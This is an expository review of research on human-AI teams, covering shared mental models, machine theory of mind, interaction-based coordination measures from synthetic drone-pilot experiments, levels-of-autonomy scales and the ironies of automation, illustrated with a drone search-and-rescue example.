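Knowing when a machine fails may be more useful to the person working with it than knowing how it works. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a team often performs best when the person and the machine both know when and how to complement each other. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) notes that accurate mental models of AI usually, but not always, helped users in earlier experiments.

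The pattern of a machine's errors affects how easily people can learn when to expect them. Suppose two programs look for a walker in 100 video clips, and each misjudges ten. One errs only in fog, and 20 of the clips are foggy. An operator who has learned this can find every error by checking those 20. If the other program's errors follow no pattern, the operator has to check all 100. The programs are equally accurate, but the first is a much better partner. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that little earlier research had compared patterns of error.

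Srivastava and colleagues provide some evidence that people can learn such a pattern. Their participants decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars, with advice from a computer. The advice was always right in one phase of the study and right 60% of the time in the other, with 90 people in each phase. In the less accurate phase, the advice failed under a specific condition that the participants did not know about. Some participants saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry before they judged the proposed trajectory. Others started with the trajectory.

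Seeing the context first improved people's own judgements and their ability to tell when the computer would be wrong. This is a good reason to show an operator the terrain and weather before the program's recommended route. The experiment also shows the danger of treating agreement as success, because someone who always agreed with the computer in the 60% phase would have had perfect sharedness on the landing decision but been right only 60% of the time.

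### Detecting divergence from what people say

Most measures of shared mental models rely on interviews, questionnaires or later analysis of recordings, so they come too late to help during the task. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) looked for mismatches in a team's dialogue instead. Twenty pairs of people had to find and photograph targets in a video game. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the photographer had strong binoculars but no descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels.

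A language-model system tracked each person's beliefs, goals and commitments from the transcripts and sorted the mismatches into four types:

- **Contradiction:** one member believes something and the other believes its opposite.
- **Omission:** one member's model lacks something that the other knows.
- **False belief:** a belief conflicts with the known facts.
- **Unsupported belief:** nothing available confirms or contradicts a belief.

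The system found 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per pair, and most were omissions. A pair's average over the first three levels correlated with its count in the fourth (r = 0.56, p = 0.01). Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. A useful alarm would have to predict when the members of a particular pair are about to lose track of each other.

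The evidence linking discrepancies to performance is weaker still. It comes from only two pairs, and the one with more discrepancies scored 5 points out of 19 while the other scored 8. The study also included no machine team members. Still, if omissions like the unnoticed recall are the most common mismatch in mixed teams too, designers should first make sure that important facts reach everyone who needs them.

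### Shared words without shared understanding

A machine can change how people talk to one another even when they do not trust it. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) gave 20 teams (69 people in total) a 40-minute puzzle about patterns of gems in treasure chests. A voice assistant joined each team's video call and played recorded clues at set times. The clues were either helpful or wrong, and the voice sounded either human or robotic.

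Teams were about 1.5 times as likely to discuss a feature of the puzzle after the assistant mentioned it, and neither the quality of the clues nor the assistant's voice made a significant difference. The assistant also influenced the teams' vocabulary. One team called the gems "diamonds" until the assistant said "gems", and then switched, even though its members came to suspect that the clues were misleading. Teams whose assistant gave wrong clues in a robotic voice did not generally adopt its names for the main features, but teams with wrong clues did adopt its incidental words. Across all teams, 77% of members disagreed that the assistant was part of the team.

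The experiment also measured how closely members agreed on six statements about their team, such as whether it knew specific strategies for its tasks. Agreement was highest in teams whose assistant was wrong and sounded robotic, and lowest in teams whose assistant was wrong and sounded human. Zvelebilova and colleagues suggest that people could easily treat the robotic voice as an outsider, which drew them together, while the human voice left them confused. This explanation is tentative because each condition had only five teams. Members who gave similar ratings could also all have been wrong about what their team knew.

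Using the same word can hide a difference in meaning. An operator may use "searched" to mean that a camera has seen the ground, while the program marks ground as "searched" once a drone has flown over it. Their messages would appear to agree until somebody asked about a place, such as a gully, that a drone had flown over but no camera had seen.

### Theory of mind in the machine

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. A machine with this ability could update its model of the operator without constantly asking questions.

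Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in a fast cooking game. Sixty-eight people each made burgers with two versions of an agent driven by GPT-4o mini, a small language model. One version had a module that inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages. Participants played three games with each version, and the ways they could exchange messages varied by group. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

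| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the team's burger-making score, but people felt somewhat better understood by the agent that had it. They judged their partner mostly by its movements and whether it avoided repeating their work. Feeling understood may still make a machine more pleasant to work with.

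Teams did worst when both members could send messages. Participants said messaging was a burden, which is plausible in a game that needs constant attention. But nearly everyone who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so typing or clicking cannot have taken much time. With only 16 to 18 people in each group, differences in skill between the groups may explain part of the result. A newer model might infer intentions better than GPT-4o mini did.

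*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) reasonably concludes that researchers should test how a machine changes the work people do with it. The false-belief test, a common alternative, checks whether a machine can work out that someone else holds a mistaken belief. The search program could pass this test and still fail to warn the operator at the right moment.

People can also misjudge what a machine knows. Suppose the operator notices that the gully is unsearched, assumes that the program has noticed too, and waits for it to send a drone. To work out why the operator is waiting, the program has to represent what the operator believes it knows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) develops this ability, called second-order theory of mind, for a machine that learns from a person's demonstrations. The machine estimates what its teacher thinks it has learned and chooses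 feedback to correct mistaken impressions.

### How much to share, and the cost of keeping it current

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a shared mental model as the overlap between team members' models. More overlap is not always better, because teams often divide work so that nobody has to know everything. Lindley and colleagues argue that members may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. The program's model has to include the fact that the operator makes the decision, but not how the operator recognises a person on video.

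A designer can find out what the operator and the program need to share by going through the dependencies in the team's interdependence table. For the warm patch, both need to know which drone is watching, how long it can stay, and who will send the replacement. A whole search might involve a dozen such items.

If each confirmation took ten seconds, confirming even a dozen by hand every five minutes would take 40% of the operator's time. It would be better for the program to compare the answers it already has and interrupt only when it finds a mismatch that could affect somebody's next action.

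Teams still have to do this work when they keep written records. Lindley and colleagues studied a scientific team, a machine-learning research team and their own group as each worked with AI agents. Their own group kept its goals, plans and 186 meeting transcripts in a shared repository. Agents consulted the written goals first, but the group often didn't update them as its thinking changed. In the machine-learning team, agents increased the amount of code and analysis and widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

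The scientific team had more success with a routine in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time and members discussed their answers. Three people each gave a different answer to one question, which exposed a disagreement they could then settle. Lindley and colleagues present these cases as illustrations rather than tests of their theory. They also cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success.

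An outdated entry can do more harm than a missing one, because the program will act on it without requesting confirmation. The search team should therefore recheck its shared entries when something casts doubt on them, such as a handover, a change to the search area or a software update. If a new version of the program recalls drones at a different battery level, for example, the operator's model of it can become wrong. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) includes accommodating system updates among 24 guidelines drawn from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 earlier papers.

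### Can a language model's stated beliefs serve as its mental model?

Sharedness is easy to calculate for a language model because it can answer almost any question about its task, but it is harder to tell whether those answers predict what it will do. The model may say that drone 2 will stay over the patch and then, in a separate step, order it home. A program with an explicit record of drone assignments can instead use the same entry to produce both the answer on the screen and the command to the drone. Lindley and colleagues therefore distinguish between people's mental models, machines' representations, and whether the actions of people and machines turn out to be compatible.

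An operator could easily mistake a program's fluent reply for a sign that it had understood. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, in which language models produced fewer of the clarifications and acknowledgements that people use to establish common ground. The models seemed to respond as if common ground already existed.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested whether language models can follow people's beliefs. They used six dialogues, totaling 1,142 utterances, between a searcher inside a building and a director with an incomplete map. Three language models and a pair of human annotators inferred both speakers' beliefs from the dialogue alone. The annotators then repeated the task with video, and their second set of annotations served as the reference answers.

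The human annotators working without video produced 233 unsupported beliefs, compared with 446 for Gemma, 645 for o3-mini and 1,510 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the annotators had more contradictions than any of the models, and more discrepancies overall than o3-mini and Gemma. The scoring was also unreliable. Each model judged its own results, and Claude also judged the annotators' results. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, only 52% of Claude's judgements about the annotators' results were correct.

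These models are also well behind current ones, so their error counts are weak evidence of how a new system would perform. Newer models will probably still have difficulty working from words alone. The models' mistakes clustered where speakers referred to places or stumbled over their words, and even people made many errors without the video. A search program should therefore get drone positions and camera coverage directly instead of inferring them from radio conversation.

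Designers can test the beliefs a program states by treating them as predictions. In a simulator, they could ask the program what it would do if drone 2's battery ran low with the ground party ten minutes away, and then run that situation. After a few hundred trials, they would know which kinds of statement an operator can rely on when planning. For facts that could cause a loss if wrong, such as which drone is on watch, the display should draw on the same record that controls the drones.

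## Can coordination be measured in the interaction itself?

Comparing an operator's answers with a program's shows what each has stored, but not whether the right message reaches the right member in time. Interactive team cognition, a theory that Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and colleagues built on experiments with drone crews, focuses on the messages themselves. Researchers can use these messages to measure coordination and detect differences between teams, but there is much less evidence that any particular pattern of coordination makes a team perform better.

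### Team cognition as an activity

*Interactive team cognition* (2013) argues that team cognition is an activity rather than a property or a product, that researchers should study it at the level of the team, and that it can't be separated from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction* describes the traditional view, which links a team's thinking to what individuals know and how that knowledge is spread among them. On that view, a researcher can test the members one by one and combine their scores.

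Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, object that a team could fail even when the right members have all the knowledge it needs, because they didn't communicate. Suppose the operator knows that the ground party is ten minutes from the warm patch, and the program's data show that the drone's battery will last six. Together, these facts mean that the drone needs a replacement, but neither teammate can work this out until one tells the other. Both would still get full marks on a knowledge test after the mission.

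This shows that knowledge is not enough. Interaction is not enough either, because the operator and the program could promptly exchange every message about the gully and still both be wrong about whether a camera had seen it. The claim worth testing is that interaction is more directly tied to a team's effectiveness than knowledge is.

### Turning messages into numbers

In Cooke's laboratory task, three members operate one simulated drone that photographs targets during 40-minute missions. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer then negotiate a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture was good. The researchers calculate a coordination score for each target from the times of these three events:

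κ = (time from information to feedback) / (time from negotiation to feedback)

If the navigator sends the information at 0 seconds, the negotiation comes at 60 seconds, and the feedback comes at 90 seconds, then κ is 90/30 = 3. If the information instead arrives at 75 seconds, κ is 15/30 = 0.5. A score below 1 means the information came after the negotiation it was meant to inform. Because κ is a ratio, a team that took twice as long over everything would get the same score.

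We can compute other measures without knowing anything about the task. Recurrence analysis identifies places where a sequence returns to an earlier state. Suppose the search team logs whether the program (P), the operator (O) or the ground party (G) sent each of nine messages.

| Order of senders | Recurrence rate | Determinism | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P O G P O G P O G | 25% | 100% | 1.58 bits |
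| P O G P O G G O P | 25% | 33% | 1.58 bits |
| P O O G P G G O P | 25% | 0% | 1.58 bits |

The recurrence rate is the share of message pairs that have the same sender. Nine messages make 36 pairs. Each of the three senders appears three times and so produces three matching pairs, which means nine of the 36 pairs match, or 25%. Determinism is the share of those matches that belong to a repeated run of at least two messages. In the middle row, the run P O G repeats once, which accounts for three of the nine matches. In the bottom row, no run repeats.

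Entropy is the same in every row because it depends on how evenly the messages are spread over the senders, not on their order. It becomes more informative when the analyst also records who each message was for and recalculates it over a sliding window of the mission. Suppose that in a routine stretch, half the messages go from program to operator and half from operator to program, so the entropy is 1 bit. A drone then fails, the ground party joins in, and the messages divide equally among four routes, which raises the entropy to 2 bits. The rise shows that the team has changed how it communicates, but not whether the change helped.

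For a real crew, the analyst usually records whether each member sent anything in each short interval, and counts a recurrence only when all the members return to an earlier state together. Silence counts as a state, so a crew that is silent for ten minutes looks very regular. These measures also ignore the content of messages, so an operator and a program that exchanged false reports on a perfect schedule would score the same as if the reports were true.

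### Two experiments with human pilots

Before giving the pilot's role to a machine, Cooke and colleagues ran two experiments with people in all three roles. In one, ten teams talked over an intercom and ten used text chat. Chat messages went unread for 10.5 seconds on average. The chat teams had lower coordination scores and a more stable pattern over time, but their performance did not differ significantly from that of the voice teams (p = 0.46). So groups can coordinate in measurably different ways without a detectable difference in performance, although ten teams per group is a small sample.

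In the other experiment, the researchers told half of 20 teams that their pilot was a computer, although all the pilots were human. The belief made no significant difference to performance, the number of messages or the recurrence measures. But the navigators and photographers who had been told this rated the pilot as a better team member. They also made more suggestions (696 against 511), which Cooke and colleagues read as a need to control the machine, but the overall difference was not significant. When asked afterwards, 90% of them said they had suspected that the pilot was a person. The question was leading, so it is hard to know how many had been deceived.

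### A synthetic pilot joins the crew

The machine pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. It had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It flew the drone and communicated with its two human teammates by text chat. Because it could not understand everything people might type, the researchers gave participants a template for their messages.

Thirty teams flew five missions each. Ten had the synthetic pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who flew expertly and followed a script for supplying and requesting information at the right moments. Each team's performance score started at 1,000 and fell for missed targets, alarms and other faults. Target efficiency measured how quickly a team got a good photograph once the target was in range.

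| Average | Expert pilot | Novice pilot | Synthetic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 398 | 249 | 293 |
| Pilot's own score | 854 | 765 | 608 |
| Target efficiency | 939 | 866 | 820 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Status updates | 25.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Repeated requests | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The teams with an expert pilot performed best. The synthetic teams did not differ significantly from the novice teams in overall performance (p = 0.18), but they handled each target less efficiently. Teams also met "roadblocks", such as an unexpected new target. The expert teams' odds of overcoming one were about four times those of the novice teams, while the novice and synthetic teams did not differ significantly. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, concluded from the same experiment that a synthetic agent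 could serve as a full teammate, but that its teamwork needed further improvement.

The best evidence for the interactive view may come from test runs before the experiment. In 120 runs with simple programs as its teammates, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, above the human novices' average. With people it averaged 608, although its knowledge of flying had not changed. Technical faults explain part of the drop, since in four missions the pilot stopped responding and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. The simple programs presumably also sent tidier messages than people did.

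Cooke and colleagues distinguish between pushing information (volunteering it) and pulling it (requesting it), and they describe the synthetic teams as pulling more than pushing. The counts only partly support this. The synthetic teams gave the fewest status updates and repeated the most requests, but they also asked about one another's status least often, about 5.5 times in the first mission, compared with 14.2 for the novice teams and 17.9 for the expert teams. The synthetic teams stood out because this number barely changed, reaching 5.8 by the fifth mission, while the novice teams' questions fell to 7.4 and the expert teams' to 12.7 as members learned to send information unasked.

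The search team's program should therefore send a battery forecast before the operator has to ask for one. The expert pilot's results suggest that such timing can help a great deal, since only the teams with that pilot improved significantly over the missions. This led Cooke and colleagues to propose that a well-designed synthetic teammate could train people in coordination just by working with them.

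### Is moderately stable coordination best?

*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) compared the same three kinds of team using dynamical measures. The synthetic teams were rigid and kept repeating the same patterns, while the novice teams were unstable. The expert teams were in between, or "metastable", with patterns that lasted for a while but could give way to others. Since the expert teams also performed best, the paper concludes that performance peaks at moderate stability.

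This is weak evidence that moderate stability *causes* good performance. The three groups differed in who flew the drone, and the moderately stable group had an expert, who would be expected to raise performance whatever the rhythm of the messages. Any three groups will also produce an inverted U when the best-performing group falls in the middle. A correlation across all 30 teams would not settle the question unless it also held among teams with the same kind of pilot.

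The rigidity may also have come partly from the set-up. People who must follow a template have fewer ways to vary their messages, and a pilot that stops responding creates silences, which can look like regularity. Both would make the synthetic teams look rigid, whether or not rigidity hurt their performance.

How moderate the expert teams look also depends on the measure. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* examined how far teams reorganised their messages, their use of the controls and the movement of the drone when conditions changed. The expert teams reorganised more across all three and overcame more roadblocks, while the synthetic teams reorganised little, so on this measure the expert teams were not in the middle. The two results are compatible, because a team could be moderately regular over a whole mission and still change a great deal when something goes wrong. But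 a designer told only to aim for "moderate stability" would not know whether to aim for moderate regularity over the mission or a large change in response to problems.

*A conceptual model of team dynamical behaviors and performance in human-autonomy teaming* (Demir, Cooke and Amazeen, 2018) also draws on a second task, in which pairs of people located victims in a simulation. Both members of each pair were human, so this task widens the range of tasks studied without adding another machine. A direct test would keep the pilot's skill constant and vary only how regularly it sent messages.

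### Breaking things on purpose

If good teams can change their pattern when they need to, the change should be visible right after a failure. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) deliberately caused failures in the same drone task. The pilot was a trained experimenter posing as a synthetic agent, so that the "agent" could fail on schedule. In some failures, a display went blank and the affected member had to get the data from teammates. In others, the pilot kept asking for information it already had, misread an instruction, or left a target before the photographer had finished.

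The researchers recorded the state of the whole system every second: who had sent or read a message, what each member was doing with the controls, and how the drone was moving. They then calculated the entropy of these states over a sliding two-minute window. After each failure, they timed how long the entropy took to become unusually high, to peak, and to settle. They expected teams with shorter times to perform better.

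In the first experiment, 22 teams flew ten missions over two sessions. Entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight, and highest when the pilot itself was at fault. But it rose by a similar amount in low-, medium- and high-performing teams. Greater reorganisation therefore indicated that something had gone wrong, not how well the team dealt with it.

Speed gave mixed results. Grimm and colleagues tested 192 correlations between their timings and various outcomes, and 32 were significant, compared with about ten expected by chance. But in about half of the significant correlations with performance, slower teams did better. The strongest correlation was in the expected direction, with teams handling the target more efficiently when their drone changed its behaviour sooner after the pilot failed (r about −0.33). Even this may be partly circular, because a drone that turns back to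 its target sooner counts as both reorganising faster and losing less time.

The timings of the messages themselves predicted almost nothing in that experiment. They predicted more in the second, in which 30 teams also faced combined failures, a gradual loss of power, a cut communication link and a simulated cyberattack. In the combined failures, teams whose message pattern shifted sooner were more likely to get their photograph (r between −0.37 and −0.43). But there were no significant correlations when the link was cut, although this should have affected the messages most. The first experiment's strongest result, on pilot failures, was not reproduced either.

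The researchers' definition of unusually high entropy also has a weakness. They compared each reading with the other readings from the same failure, so that every failure would yield a reorganisation time. A team that hardly changed would still receive one.

These measures are attractive in practice because they are fast. *Prospects for Augmenting Team Interactions* considers systems that would give a team feedback on its coordination as it works. On present evidence, a rise in entropy could reasonably prompt an operator to check whether something is wrong, but it would be a poor basis for grading the crew or for having a machine take over.

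### Teammates built on language models

A current language model could understand a request however the operator worded it, so it would not need the template that limited the synthetic pilot's teammates. That would remove one likely cause of rigid coordination. The model could still send a battery warning too late, or three times, because fluency does not supply the sense of timing that the expert pilot's script provided.

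Such teammates may also coordinate in ways that message-based measures miss. In Zhang and colleagues' cooking game with a language-model agent, people sent hardly any messages, but the partners adjusted to each other's movements throughout. Measuring that coordination would require analyzing actions as well as messages, as Grimm and colleagues did.

Recurrence and entropy capture when people speak but not what they say. Language models could be used to analyze the content, as in the system that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used to find mismatched beliefs in dialogue. Combining the two approaches could distinguish a crew that is usefully quiet from one in which nobody has noticed the problem.

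*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 and found that research often neglects adaptability and concentrates on roles, delegation and shared mental models. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues took place in laboratories. Crews that have worked together for months may settle into patterns that cannot appear in a seven-hour session.

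### Where the two views part

The interactive and shared-knowledge views overlap in practice, because a team member needs some idea of what the others don't know to volunteer information at the right moment. Their predictions differ when a team has good shared knowledge but poor interaction, or the reverse.

| Change to the team | If shared knowledge matters most | If interaction matters most |
|---|---|---|
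| Members learn more about one another's jobs, but message timing stays the same | Clear improvement | Little improvement |
| Messages become more timely, but knowledge stays the same | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
| A newcomer with the same knowledge replaces a member | Little loss | A loss until the team forms a new pattern |

Existing evidence is not enough to choose between the shared-knowledge view and the interactive view. The meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus supports the shared-knowledge view, but it is only correlational. In the experiment on beliefs about the pilot, the 20 teams improved from 174 points in their first mission to 268 in their fifth, and observers also rated their teamwork more highly. Yet tests of how members related the task's main concepts showed no significant change in either agreement or accuracy. This combination fits the interactive view,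 but the test covered only 11 terms, one of which the researchers had included twice by mistake, and members first took it after a mission, when they may already have learned most of what it measured.

A better experiment would give every team the same software pilot, with the same flying skill. The pilot would volunteer information at the right moments in half the teams and supply the same information only on request in the other half. In half the teams in each group, members would also study one another's jobs until they and the pilot gave the same correct answers to a set of questions. Comparing the four groups would show how much timing and knowledge each contribute, and whether either helps only when combined with the other. Partway through, the researchers would swap members between teams with the same training to test the last row of the table.

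The experiment would have to be much larger than its predecessors. The synthetic and novice teams differed by 44 points, about half a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need roughly 70 teams in each group, compared with the ten that Cooke and colleagues had. With a program as the pilot, each team needs only two people, so the experiment would take about 280 people.

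## What is a level of autonomy, and how does it affect performance?

In the experiments with drone crews, the researchers changed who flew the aircraft but not what the pilot could decide. A designer has to choose both. The second choice is usually described as a level of autonomy, a position on a scale of how a person and a machine divide a function. In simple laboratory tasks, raising the level tends to improve routine results but leave people worse off when the machine fails. The evidence is much more limited for experts doing complex work, and even more so for current AI agents.

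### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on operating undersea vehicles remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), and most researchers now use their version. The table applies it to one decision in the search for the missing walker: what to do when drone 2's battery runs low.

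| Level | What the computer does | When drone 2's battery runs low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator watches the gauge and decides |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The program shows every possible recall and swap |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | It shows the best two |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests recalling drone 2 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It recalls drone 2 when the operator presses "yes" |
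| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It recalls drone 2 after 20 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It recalls drone 2 and posts a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It recalls drone 2 and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It posts a notice only for recalls it rates as important |
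| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It recalls drone 2 and accepts no objection |

Up to level 6, the levels differ in how much say the person has before anything happens. From level 7 on, the computer acts without approval, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. The program that recalled the drone from the warm patch was at level 7. A notice that repeated until the operator acknowledged it would probably have saved the watch without changing the program's level.

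The level of autonomy in the search team varies by task, so no single level describes the whole team. The operator decides when to move the fleet to the next valley (level 1) and approves closer looks (level 5). The program recalls drones and reassigns strips, then shows the operator what it has done (level 7 for both). The autopilots set the motor speeds without consulting anyone (level 10). These five levels average 6, at which a person has a limited time to veto, but none of the team's tasks works that way. The average also means little because the levels are ranks, and nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal.

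### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues saw that the ten levels mostly describe who chooses an action, which is only part of the work. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A machine can have a different level of autonomy at each stage. The next table gives the level at each stage for three of the search team's decisions, using only low, medium and high.

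| Stage | Recall a drone | Send a drone down for a closer look | Move the fleet to the next valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | High: program reads the batteries | High: cameras film the ground | High: program logs the flights |
| Analyse it | High: program forecasts the time left | Medium: program flags warm spots, operator judges them | High: program marks strips as searched |
| Select an action | High: program decides | Medium: program proposes, operator approves | Low: operator decides |
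| Carry it out | High: drone flies home | High: drone descends | High: drones fly there |
| *Place on the ten-level scale* | *7* | *5* | *1* |

The last column shows why the gully went unseen. The operator decided to move the fleet based on a map that the program had filled in alone, and the error arose in the analysis stage. The ten-level scale leaves this stage out, so moving the fleet looks like an entirely human decision. (Sheridan and Verplank's original level 1 already let the computer carry out what the person had decided.)

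Some researchers use the degree of automation as a single measure across the stages. It rises with a higher level at any stage and with automation of later stages. Two arrangements can be ranked by degree only when one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. Recalling a drone has a higher degree than taking a closer look or moving the fleet. Those two decisions cannot be ranked against each other, because taking a closer look is less automated in analysis but more automated in selection. They are nevertheless four levels apart on the ten-level scale.

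Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design procedure. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and checks how it affects the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong decision would be, and adjusts the levels.

The stages are less separate than they appear in the procedure. A program that shows the operator only the clips with a warm spot above some threshold is formally just filtering information, but it is also deciding that nobody will take a closer look at the other clips.

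### A scale for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The agents it covers are software built around AI models that can act, for example by browsing the web or running code.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | Controls the whole workflow |
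| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | Can approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

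They illustrate the levels with one request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, using the same model and tools at every level. At level 2, the user might leave the reading to the agent and analyse the data themselves. At level 4, the agent chooses the datasets and asks the user for a password or to confirm the format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

They keep the model fixed to show their main point, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision.

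The scale ties together how often the machine must request approval and whether the person may override it, although a designer can set these separately. The search program requests approval only before certain actions, so its operator is an approver. But the operator may also take direct command of any drone, as a collaborator may. A designer can keep that option even if the program requests approval less often.

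Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. Testers would have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then repeat them with more and more help until it passed a threshold. A certificate meant to set a ceiling should not give a lower rating for incompetence, but this test would, which partly undoes their own distinction between autonomy and capability. For example, an agent that never asks permission and often gets things wrong would fail the solo round, so it could not be rated at level 5, although nothing would stop it from acting alone.

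Other papers already build on these scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance controls at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents Feng and colleagues' levels alongside an earlier set by Morris and colleagues. In Morris's set, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas in Feng's, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3, so "a level 3 agent" is ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

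### The case against scales

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop debating levels of autonomy. Its task force argued that levels direct attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. A year later, Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues listed the usefulness of levels as one of seven "deadly myths" about autonomous systems. They objected that autonomy is not a single quantity, since a machine may be able to look after itself without being free to choose its goals, or the reverse. Bradshaw's alternative, interdependence analysis, identifies who can help whom with each subtask, without using a scale of autonomy.

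In the National Academies committee's view, Sheridan's levels were a general description of how people and automation interact, and people have wrongly taken them to imply a conflict between human and machine control.

Some practitioners have tried levels and dropped them. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) cites a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how airlines use flight automation. Several airlines began with a policy that defined levels in a strict hierarchy. They found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't form a hierarchy, so they rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels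 asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

The engineer David Kaber defended levels in the paper that Jamieson and Skraaning were answering. By their account, Kaber conceded that individual experiments conflict, but called the models "handy" and warned against discarding them before researchers had something better to offer designers. Kaber wanted more detailed models and pointed to the car industry, where the engineering body SAE has adopted six levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and that SAE's levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both help control the car.

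The objections are valid against giving a whole machine one number, as the search team's meaningless average of 6 shows. They apply much less to an experiment in which researchers hold the task constant and change only who selects the action. There, a level is just a label for an experimental condition, and its usefulness depends on whether people's performance changes with it in a regular way.

### The ironies of automation

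Researchers had reason to expect this pattern long before they had much data. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to the operators of an industrial plant once a computer runs it. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes cause new problems. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

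The operator of an automated system usually has to watch the computer and take over when it fails. This is hard because people cannot pay attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens. If the computer was given the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator also cannot check its decisions in real time.

Taking over is even harder, because skills fade without practice and an operator who has not been controlling the plant lacks a detailed sense of its current state. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

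The engineer Mica Endsley later summarized much of this as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice critical information and take over successfully when needed.

The conundrum can offset much of the benefit of a more reliable program. Suppose a search program makes 50 wrong decisions in 1,000, and an alert operator catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. A better program makes 10 wrong decisions in 1,000, but the operator has grown used to it being right and catches 30% of them, so 7 get through. Cutting wrong decisions by 80% has reduced uncaught errors by only 30%.

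However, the number of uncaught errors could not have risen, because even an operator who had stopped looking would have let through only the 10 errors the new program makes. A more reliable machine can increase the number of uncaught errors only if it still makes more errors than used to go uncaught. These counts don't measure how bad each error is, and the few that remain may be the hardest for an unprepared operator to recover from.

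### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help while it worked and to do more harm when it failed. Wickens named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

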